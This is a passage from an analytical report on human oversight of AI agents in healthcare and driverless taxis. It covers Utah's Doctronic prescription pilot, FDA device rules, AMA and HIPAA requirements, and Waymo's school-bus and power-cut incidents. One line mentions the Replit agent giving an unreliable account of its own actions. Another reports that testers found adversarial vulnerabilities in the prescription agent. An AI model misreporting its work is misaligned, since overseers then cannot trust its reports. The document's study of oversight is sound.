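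Sampling in the third phase is good at finding common faults but can take months to find a rare one. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals and handles 1,000 a month. Doctors who check 10% of renewals would have about a one-in-ten chance of seeing such a mistake in any month, so they would take about ten months on average to find the first.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the agent, but sets no minimum scores. Officials have said that the agent must show "consistent safety" before the second phase, without giving a figure. The agreement would therefore let officials advance an agent that doctors agreed with 91% of the time, or hold back one with a 99% rate.

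### The board asks for a halt

Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, says he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. In their letter, they argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who don't get one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

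The state refused the next day. Officials answered in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. They also criticized the board for reaching its recommendation outside a public meeting. The American College of Physicians (2026) joined the critics in June and urged the board to push for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

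The officials did make concessions on some drugs. In the May memorandum, they proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the rest of its class. For three blood thinners, they proposed asking patients before each refill about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned operations, and referring any "yes" to a doctor. The first supply would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor around day 90. By July, Perrone reports, the state had removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) puts the number at two.

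Utah has released little information about the agent's security. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page, mentioned that outside testers had found "potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage". The office judged that the safeguards substantially limit harm to "typical users", and that hard stops prevent the agent from supplying controlled substances. The page also reported no serious safety incidents. The hard stops address the most obvious abuse, but an attacker isn't a typical user. Without knowing what the testers did, an outsider can't tell whether someone could get the wrong drug from the permitted list.

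By August the state had set up a working group with the board and begun an independent review of the results, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In October it announced three more healthcare pilots, this time with outside evaluators, Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. One of the new companies, Nolla Health, met with the board before it got approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews of its prescriptions.

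### Five months of results

In May, Utah published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%, which a second doctor then reviewed. The breakdown below scales the figures from TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare to 1,000 requests.

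| Agent's decision | Doctors' view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second would have renewed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor would have renewed yet | 22 |
| Refer to a doctor | Appropriate | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Too cautious | 87 |

For every 1,000 requests, the agent working alone would have renewed between 22 and 65 prescriptions about which a doctor wanted more information. Few of these renewals would necessarily have caused harm. Doctronic rated the disagreements it reported in the early months as posing no risk, a minor risk or a minor-to-moderate risk. Still, the results fall far short of the 250 consecutive error-free reviews assumed above, unless requests for more information don't count as errors.

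Fierce Healthcare also reports that at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. That figure is biased in the agent's favor, because the second doctor saw only the cases where the first had objected, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. A second review of the approved renewals might have found some that the first doctor should have questioned. The second doctors also overruled about two in three objections. If doctors differ that much, agreement with any one of them is a weak test of the agent's recommendations.

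Doctronic's own physicians did the review, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. If it contained 250 requests, for example, the agent would have recommended 180 renewals, and the 95% interval around the 91% figure would be about 86% to 94%.

### Why agreement is weak evidence of safety

Before the launch, Doctronic's main evidence was a study by its own scientists of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. It reported that the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, or all but four. The 95% confidence interval for the true disagreement rate is about 0.2% to 2%, so even in urgent-care visits like these, the AI and the clinician might disagree in as many as one in 50.

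The study also reported that the AI's and the clinician's leading diagnoses matched in only 81% of cases. They differed in 95 visits, and in at least 91 of those the plans still matched. A matching plan can therefore hide a wrong diagnosis, though that may be harmless, since a doctor would recommend rest and fluids for many viral infections.

Urgent care also tests a different skill. A patient with a new complaint describes symptoms, and the clinician has to work out what is wrong. A patient who wants a refill already has a diagnosis and may feel fine. The task then is to find out whether, for example, kidney function or blood pressure has changed since the last prescription, or another doctor has added a drug. This difference supports the view of Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, who told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

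Even if the reviewing doctor agreed with the agent on every renewal, that wouldn't show that patients do well, because the doctor judges each renewal from the information the agent has gathered. Suppose a patient on the blood thinner apixaban has black stools, a sign of internal bleeding, and the agent doesn't ask about them. If the agent recommends renewal and the doctor agrees, the case counts as a success in the agreement rate even though the patient is still bleeding.

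To measure outcomes, the state would have to follow patients for months, count hospital admissions and gaps in treatment, and compare the results with those of similar patients who renewed through a clinic. Utah has said it will track adherence and safety outcomes, but most measures of benefit are due in later phases, and in the spring it had no robust evidence of benefit.

### Access and missed warnings

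The case for the pilot starts with patients who run out of medicine because they can't get an appointment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider, and says new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. The shortage may worsen. An executive at Intermountain Health, a large Utah hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

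The office also cites an estimate that failure to take medicine as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year. The estimate doesn't show how much of this problem Doctronic could solve. Matt Pavelle, the company's co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, but his examples of friction include being unable to afford the drug, and an agent that renews prescriptions doesn't lower the drug's price.

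Supporters can also point out that ordinary renewals are often cursory. In many clinics a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of 30 days' supply or the quantity last dispensed without the prescriber's authorisation. An agent that asks every patient about side effects may well be more thorough than that. The office concedes that the comparison is incomplete, since a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may know their history. It also accepts that missing records matter most in chronic disease care, which Doctronic's agent handles.

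Smith objects that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a clinician who hears about a headache or rash at a renewal has to judge whether the drug is causing it. Doctronic would reply that its agent asks about new symptoms every time. Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, says the agent has so far been too cautious, and the 87 needless referrals per 1,000 requests support him. But the 22 renewals that neither doctor would have approved show that an agent can be too cautious with some patients and not cautious enough with others.

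Asking patients questions also can't reveal what they don't know. A commentator in Drug Topics (2026) observed that the agent can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. However, the agreement doesn't require the pharmacist to measure it.

Access to the patient's medical records would fill part of the gap. The office considered requiring either those records or a free video appointment with a clinician for renewal, but recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to share their records or take the appointment. It worried that a strict rule would shut out people without a regular doctor, and argued that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which records matter most. Neither reason is very convincing. People without records could still take the free appointment, and in the same memorandum the office asks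 for recent blood tests before patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, can continue. The stricter rule would be less convenient for patients and take up some of the company's clinicians' time, but that seems justified for drugs that can do damage unnoticed.

Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported that critics also feared people with addictions would manipulate the agent. Excluding controlled substances addresses most of this concern, because software enforces the list of allowed drugs and a patient can't add to it by persuading the agent. Patients who hide a symptom to get their usual medicine are harder to protect. They can also hide it from a doctor, though a doctor may notice that they look unwell.

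Flecainide was still on the list after the state's own experts had vetted it, and the state proposed removing the drug only after members of its medical and pharmacy boards criticised the list in public. Consulting them earlier would probably have kept flecainide off the list. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, attributes the resistance mainly to doctors' economic fears. Some doctors may have such a motive, but the board members' criticism was still useful in practice.

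Staged release is the best part of the design. Almost a year after the launch, doctors had apparently checked every renewal the agent issued, and the state can cancel the agreement at any time. The weakness is that a single count covers all the drugs, from vitamin D to blood thinners. Nolla's agent prescribes only eight acne creams and gels, and doctors check its first 100 patients in advance. Even if they find no errors, the true error rate could still be 3%, which is tolerable when the likeliest harm is dry or peeling skin. August AI also has an agreement with the state to renew long-term medicines. In its final phase, at least 5% of prescriptions in each class must still be checked, according to Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?*. That protects the smaller classes better than Doctronic's overall sample does. But its first stage is again 250 refills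 across all classes, so a class with few patients could reach the second stage with almost no refills checked.

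## Healthcare: the FDA and the American Medical Association on AI that acts

Utah could waive its own licensing rules for Doctronic's prescription agent, but not federal medical device law, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces. Whether that law covers an agent depends mostly on what the maker intends the agent to do.

### When software is a medical device

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is a medical device, even if it consists only of software. Congress excluded some medical software from this definition in December 2016, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One exclusion covers administrative support for a healthcare facility, including appointment schedules. Another covers clinical decision support, which helps a professional choose a diagnosis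 or treatment, if the software meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, who still decides.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

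The FDA published its final guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the text. The conditions are law, but the guidance only explains how the FDA currently interprets them, and a company may meet them in another way.

To help healthcare professionals independently review software's suggestions, the FDA recommends telling them which patients the software is for, what information it uses, how its developer built and tested it, and what is missing from the patient's record. In one FDA example, a developer trained software on 100,000 cases from ten clinics to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The doctor can't see which facts about the patient influenced the suggestion, so the FDA considers the software a medical device.

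A recommendation based on a cited guideline is easier to review than one supported only by a language model's explanation, because a doctor can check the guideline against the patient's results. The model's explanation may be as unreliable as the Replit agent's account of its own actions.

Review also takes time, so the FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the review condition. Another reason is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack can therefore be exempt from FDA oversight, but software that predicts one within 24 hours can't. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision becomes time-critical.

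The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, such as a specific antibiotic, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such software is still legally a device, and the FDA could reverse this policy without a vote in Congress.

### Why an agent that acts first fits badly

The exclusion assumes that a professional reviews the software's recommendation and then decides. An agent that sends a prescription before anyone reviews it has replaced the professional's decision, even if a doctor reads the agent's log that evening.

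An agent that fails these conditions is a device only if it also has a medical purpose. Reordering gloves for a clinic, for example, is not a medical purpose.

A developer can stay closer to the exclusion by having the agent only draft prescriptions, which the records system holds until a clinician signs them. The clinician also needs time to review each draft. A clinician who signs 200 drafts an hour has 18 seconds for each, which is hardly enough for an independent review, even if the software provides everything the FDA recommends.

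### Three tasks at a diabetes clinic

Suppose a clinic wants one agent to book check-ups, draft treatment recommendations for its doctors and change patients' insulin doses. The FDA looks at each function separately, so its conclusion about one doesn't settle the others.

| Task | Status under current law | Reason | Evidence for the FDA before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a check-up | Not a device | Administrative support | None |
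| Draft treatment options from the patient's record | Not a device if it meets all four conditions | A doctor can review the basis before deciding | None, though doctors should get a summary of the developer's tests |
| Change an insulin dose | Device | The agent acts on the patient's treatment | Evidence of safety and effectiveness, in an amount that depends on the risk and the type of application |

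The booking agent falls outside medical device law only while it does administrative work. If a patient mentions vomiting and extreme thirst, which can be signs of a diabetic emergency, and the agent decides that a Thursday appointment is soon enough, it has made a medical judgement. The clinic could use software to transfer any call that mentions symptoms to a nurse.

Whether device law covers the drafting task depends on the data the agent uses. The FDA lists a program that reads laboratory glucose results and lists next steps for a professional as an example of software outside device law. But software that checks a continuous glucose monitor's readings every 30 minutes and alerts the professional to low blood sugar is a device, because it analyses a pattern and supports urgent decisions. An agent that meets the conditions could stop meeting them after the clinic connects it to patients'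 glucose monitors.

The guidance has a close precedent for an agent that changes a patient's dose. Software that calculates a mealtime insulin dose for a patient is a device, even though the patient decides whether to inject it. The agent would make the change without that final check by the patient.

Device law allows software to act. In 2016 the FDA approved an insulin pump system that automatically adjusts the background dose using readings from a glucose sensor. A company can often get a moderate-risk device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. This would be harder for an agent built on a language model, because MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. The company would probably have to produce more evidence of its own.

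### What the FDA is considering

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. These devices are harder to test thoroughly than an insulin pump, whose software takes a few measurements and applies fixed limits, because generative AI accepts almost any input and can respond differently to the same input. On its web page for the paper, the FDA says the document is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy. The agency has also left open whether it would need new legal powers.

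*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) rates risk by what the software does and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The four levels of activity are informing, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. Lenz compares the two ratings to the probability and severity of harm, because harm becomes more likely as oversight decreases.

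Software can move between these levels during use. In its client summary *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter describes a chatbot that begins with general information and becomes more directive as the conversation continues. A developer who tests only the opening answers would miss the shift.

The FDA is considering testing such devices with a competency assessment loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. A device would first take standard tests of clinical knowledge, analysis, safety and communication. An agent would also have to show that it can plan and carry out several steps safely. The developer would then confirm the results under clinical conditions, using one or more of the methods below.

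| Method | How it would work for the insulin agent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The agent chooses doses for past patients | How those patients would have responded to its doses |
| Shadow deployment | The agent chooses doses during live appointments, but doctors treat the patients as usual | The effects of its doses, and whether staff would notice its errors |
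| Standardised patient interactions | The agent questions people who play patients from a script | Problems that the script leaves out |
| Clinician adjudication | Experts judge the agent's choices | Mistakes that the experts would also make |
| Prospective study | Patients receive doses the agent has chosen, under the study's safeguards | Rare harms, unless the study is large |

The FDA says a prospective study may not always be necessary. That is reasonable for drafted recommendations, which a doctor can reject. It is much less convincing for an agent that changes insulin doses on its own, because the other methods never show how those doses affect patients.

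Digital Health Insights reports that the FDA suggests comparing the performance of either the device alone or a clinician and device working together, depending on the intended use. The clinic's agent would need to be measured alone if no doctor approves its doses, because a good result for the pair wouldn't show that the agent is safe on its own.

Such comparisons need many patients. If doctors chose a harmful dose in 2% of cases and the agent did so in 1%, a study would need about 2,300 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Lenz notes that the FDA is asking for advice on sample sizes. She also finds no discussion of how a company should set the requirements that determine its pass marks, and she thinks companies should do this before choosing tests.

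The analogy with a doctor's training has limits too. A doctor who passes a difficult examination can usually be trusted to read a dose off a label, but METR's uneven results suggest that a model that passes may still fail at simpler tasks. Testing a device on the exact tasks it will perform is therefore more informative than a general certificate of competency.

### Monitoring after sale

Because no test can cover every input, the FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the standard tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of the device's work, and watch for declining performance. Lenz says the agency has made similar suggestions before but has been reluctant to follow them.

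This exchange makes more sense for some tasks than others. If an agent drafts poor diet advice, a monthly review may catch the error before it does much damage. An insulin overdose can kill within hours, so a monthly review would mainly protect later patients.

The device can also change after approval because another company supplies its underlying model and may update it. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes, and which ones should need its permission in advance. A device maker can already agree with the agency on certain changes beforehand, in a predetermined change control plan. The insulin agent would be safer if it kept using the tested version of the model until the new one had passed the same tests.

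In its discussion paper, the FDA asks separately whether agents need extra safeguards because they use tools and reduce the opportunity for human review. The FDA acknowledges that some agents may not be medical devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The law firm warns that formal guidance could take months or years. For earlier kinds of AI, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

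### Comments and newer proposals

The comment period on the paper closed on 19 October. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported on 3 November that they came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports rating devices by independence and consequences, but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. It fears that small differences in how a device is described could lead to very different requirements, and that companies would then design products around the categories instead of the risks. It also rightly prefers tests of specific tasks to claims of general competency.

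The Chamber is less persuasive when it asks the FDA not to presume that software for patients is riskier. It argues that a tool that prepares questions for a doctor's visit is safer than one that recommends an immediate change of medicine. That is true, but a patient using the second tool at home usually has no professional to catch an error. The presumption could apply unless a company shows that a qualified person reviews the output in time.

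The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of American doctors, has called for risk-based FDA oversight of generative AI. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. States license doctors and the FDA regulates products, so an agent that prescribes is arguably subject to both.

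On 29 October, Senator Bill Cassidy released a discussion draft of the PATIENT AI Act, which would specify which health AI products the FDA oversees and which fall to the federal office for health information technology. It would also let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* reports. The draft is open for comment until 1 December. Cassidy leaves the Senate at the end of the year, as Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) notes, so someone else would have to take the bill further.

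On 13 November the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which run the largest public health insurance programmes, published a roadmap for AI in medicine. According to the National Law Review's *CMS Releases Expansive Clinical Super Intelligence Roadmap*, it supports a competency-based approach to device approval and a national standard that would replace differing state rules. The roadmap is not binding, but a national standard could affect experiments like Utah's.

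The roadmap's test for medical AI is whether it is "better than today". Present care is a fairer comparison than perfection, especially for patients who can't get an appointment. However, an agent can be better on average and still worse for a particular group, such as patients with kidney disease. In one study the roadmap cites, Microsoft's MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 85.5% of challenging cases, compared with about 20% for practising doctors. The study tested diagnosis, so it doesn't show that an agent can safely change a dose.

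### How an agent could earn authority

Clinics that want to use agents now can't wait for the FDA to finish. On 13 October, the AMA published a non-binding framework for them, based on the principle that clinical authority should be "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Kallur describes the framework's four topics in a legal summary, and the diabetes clinic could apply them as follows.

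| Topic | What the clinic has to decide | A possible answer for the insulin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The task, the patients and the setting | Adjust background insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes, outside hospital |
| Evidence and risk | What shows that the agent can do this, and what happens if it fails | Results for similar patients, with dangerously low blood sugar as the main harm |
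| Authority and oversight | What the agent may do, and under what conditions | Change a dose by at most 10%, once a week, with a doctor on call |
| Accountability | Who answers for the risks and outcomes | The supplier for the model, the clinic for its settings, the doctor for cases referred to them |

The AMA recommends that clinics keep reassessing the evidence and the agent's authority. In practice, the clinic should decide in advance what result would justify each increase in authority. The agent might first choose doses without affecting care, then propose doses for a doctor to approve, and only later make small changes alone. If the clinic requires 95% confidence that fewer than one dose in 1,000 is harmful, it needs about 3,000 independent cases without a harmful dose. A small clinic would take years to collect that many cases, so it would have to rely on a larger study whose patients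 resemble its own.

If the supplier replaces the model or low blood sugar becomes more common, software should restrict the agent to proposing doses, not changing them, until the clinic has tested it again. Software should also enforce the 10% limit on each change. This limit reduces the harm from any single change but doesn't prevent a series of wrong changes in the same direction, so the clinic should also cap the total change.

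This gradual approach is in tension with the AMA's other policies. At its 2026 annual meeting, the AMA adopted the principle that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. An agent that has earned authority to change doses makes decisions, even if a doctor supervises it. The two positions are compatible only if doctors continue to exercise real oversight, and the AMA has reason to worry that they won't.

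The AMA warned in a liability brief published on 29 October that courts might blame doctors who couldn't adequately oversee or override an AI system, Mintz reports. The AMA's framework would assign responsibility according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. This rule benefits doctors, but it is also sensible. If a supplier changes the model without telling the clinic, for example, only the supplier could have prevented the resulting errors. Courts don't have to follow the AMA, so the clinic should write this division of responsibility into its contract with the supplier.

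### What privacy law requires

All three tasks at the diabetes clinic require patients' records. The 1996 Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects such records when healthcare providers, insurers or their contractors hold them. It has no exception for AI. Jeff Wurzburg, a health lawyer, says in TechTarget's *Q&A* that users of AI tools must still meet all of HIPAA's requirements, even though the law hasn't caught up with AI that takes actions.

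HIPAA's Security Rule requires an organisation to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic records. Integrity matters particularly when an agent has write access, because a wrong entry can mislead the next doctor. The organisation must also control access, give each user a unique identity and log system activity. IMDA's advice to give each agent its own account would help the clinic meet these duties.

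HIPAA also generally limits access to the minimum necessary for the purpose, with exceptions such as disclosures to a clinician for treatment. The booking task needs names, contact details and the type of appointment, but not laboratory results. If the clinic uses one agent for all three tasks, it should give each task separate permissions. Guda and colleagues expected least privilege and audit trails to carry over from finance to healthcare, and HIPAA already requires a version of both.

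If an outside company handles identifiable records for the clinic, HIPAA requires a contract, called a business associate agreement, that commits the company to protecting the records and reporting breaches. A legal guide on Mondaq advises that before staff enter patient data into an AI system, the clinic should know where the data goes, who can see it, and whether the provider keeps it or trains models on it.

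A consumer tool's privacy settings can't replace that contract. Suppose a nurse turns off model training in her personal account and then gives the agent a patient's record. The tool's provider may still store the text, the clinic can't see what the agent did with it, and nobody has promised to tell the clinic about a breach. The nurse can also turn training back on. But HIPAA doesn't regulate what patients do with their own information, including giving it to the same tool.

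Removing patients' identities is another way to share data under HIPAA. The Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) describes the two accepted methods: an expert can determine that the risk of identification is very small, or the organisation can remove a fixed list of identifiers. Either method can work for testing an agent on old cases, but is little use once the agent is running, because booking an appointment or changing a dose requires identifying the patient.

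## Safety-critical use: driverless taxis

A driverless taxi's software only drives, and unlike a general-purpose language agent, it can't be persuaded to do other tasks, such as sending an email. This report includes it because regulators have let it act without a person approving each move, a stage that Doctronic's agent in Utah apparently hasn't reached. Its record is also unusually public, because operators must report crashes and safety defects to the federal government and answer state regulators' questions in writing.

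Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest American operator. It runs about 4,000 cars in more than ten cities and provides over 500,000 paid trips a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

### The controls on a driverless taxi

Waymo classes its system as Level 4 on a scale from the engineering body SAE International. At that level, as NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) explains, the car does all the driving itself, but only in certain areas or conditions. If something fails, the car has to bring itself to a safe stop, because no driver is there to take over. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and recommends changes but can't order them.)

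Restricting where a driverless taxi may drive limits the actions it can take. If software keeps the car off freeways, the car can't cause a freeway crash, however badly it drives. Limits on driving conditions are weaker because the car must first recognise the condition. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes Waymo cars that might detect a flooded lane on a higher-speed road and slow down, but not stop.

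When a car's driving system cannot determine what to do, it can request help from a remote assistant, a form of human approval in which a person provides information or advice for a single difficult maneuver.

Public authorities provide outside checks on driverless taxis. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and, to carry passengers, from the Public Utilities Commission. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't license driverless cars before they go on the road, but it collects crash reports, investigates defects and oversees recalls. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA that day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026).

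A safety case should connect all these measures. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

### Passing stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus, according to The Robot Report. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

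*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo had to submit to NHTSA for its recall, explains the fault. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could register itself as blocking the bus and drive on. As with Knight Capital's trading software, a change to one part of a program caused dangerous behaviour in an older part.

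| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo has installed the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known incident: a car slows to 5 mph, then passes a bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides on an urgent fix |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all the cars |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
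| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

The cars already had the fix, so the recall changed nothing in them. It was useful because it required Waymo to put the cause and the dates on record and allowed NHTSA to check later whether the remedy worked. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions.

Eight weeks passed between the first known incident and the last update. Austin's school district, which had counted 19 violations, asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during student pickup and drop-off. NHTSA asked the company whether it would comply. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. The pause would have reduced service by a few hours a day, but it would have protected children even if Waymo had misidentified the cause.

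The fix didn't end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus loading children. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A human agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car left its safe position and drove past the extended stop arms.

Waymo could require a second agent to agree before a car stopped for a possible school bus moves on, while letting any one agent tell it to keep waiting. This would occasionally hold up traffic unnecessarily, but the delay would usually be short.

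Waymo's Safety Board had also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The comparison with human drivers is fair, and the Austin incident supports it. The NTSB counted six vehicles that passed the bus, one Waymo and five ordinary passenger cars. However, a software fault can affect every car in the fleet at once, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one car.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if police or a bus camera catch it.

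### 829 cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote assistance that it is safe to cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

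Waymo (2026) later gave the Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal and answers slowed, which left some cars standing at junctions. Waymo suspended its taxi service at 5:55 pm. From noon to 11 pm, its cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, though some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car.

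A simple model shows how a modest rise in questions can stop much of a fleet. Suppose there are N cars, each of which drives for Z minutes on average between questions, and c agents, who need s minutes for each answer. If the cars ask faster than the agents can reply, the average wait, including the answer itself, settles at about

W = N × s / c − Z.

The table uses invented numbers: 800 cars, ten agents and half a minute per answer.

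| Driving time between questions | Average wait | Cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | About half a minute | 7 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 200 |
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 400 |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 600 |

When cars ask for help twice as often as usual, the wait rises from half a minute to ten minutes. If each car asks once every ten minutes, the company would need about 40 agents to keep waits short, four times its usual number. Staffing for average demand therefore doesn't work when one event makes every car need help at once. Waiting cars can also block cars that need no help. According to a commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free particular cars first.

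*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. The agency found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city acknowledges that it can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

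Stopping when in doubt is a sensible default for one car, much as OpenClaw refuses a command when it needs approval and can't reach anybody. A stationary car keeps its passengers fairly safe, but it can delay a patient in an ambulance several streets away. The car therefore has to get out of the traffic lane when it stops, and somebody has to be able to move it if it can't move itself. SFCTA reports that Waymo and officials agreed at a city hearing that Waymo relied too much on emergency workers to move its cars.

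Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions about dark signals. It can also mark an area as without power, so that cars there ask less often. This reduces the load on human agents by removing some of their checks. That may be right if the agents nearly always told the cars to go. But Waymo doesn't tell the commission how often they told a car to wait, so an outsider can't judge what the checks prevented.

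The company told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for its new rules. The city disagrees and wants operators to prepare emergency plans in proportion to the size of their fleets, consult local agencies and test the plans in joint exercises. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies autonomous vehicles, says regulators should go further and demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

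The city has the better argument. In June 2025, its dispatchers had already struggled to get an effective response from the hotline, and it took a text message from the mayor to get one. Waymo could also test the remote service without waiting for an earthquake, by replaying the questions from 20 December at the volume expected from a fleet twice the size and measuring the wait times.

### What a permit can enforce

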